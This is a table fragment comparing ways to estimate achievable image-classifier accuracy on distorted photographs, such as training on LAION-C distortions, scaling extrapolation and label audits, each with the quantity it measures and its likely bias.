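| Training on the test distortion (*LAION-C*) | What one informed system achieves on new photographs | Better training might extract more | Only sampling error, but it is too high as a target for unseen distortions |
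| Training on other obfuscations (Stimberg and colleagues) | How well present methods transfer | Poor transfer hides information that is in the image | Only sampling error |
| Extrapolating from model and data size (Bartoldson and colleagues) | The limit of one training method | A new method could beat the curve | The formula may level off too late, or never |
| Showing people the model's failures (Bartoldson and colleagues) | Failures that people can recognise | The observers have limits of their own | It accepts all of the model's correct answers |
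| Label audit (Volkov and colleagues) | Photographs with a correct label | Models can learn wrong labels, and many errors vanish with broad classes | It ignores the damage from obfuscation |
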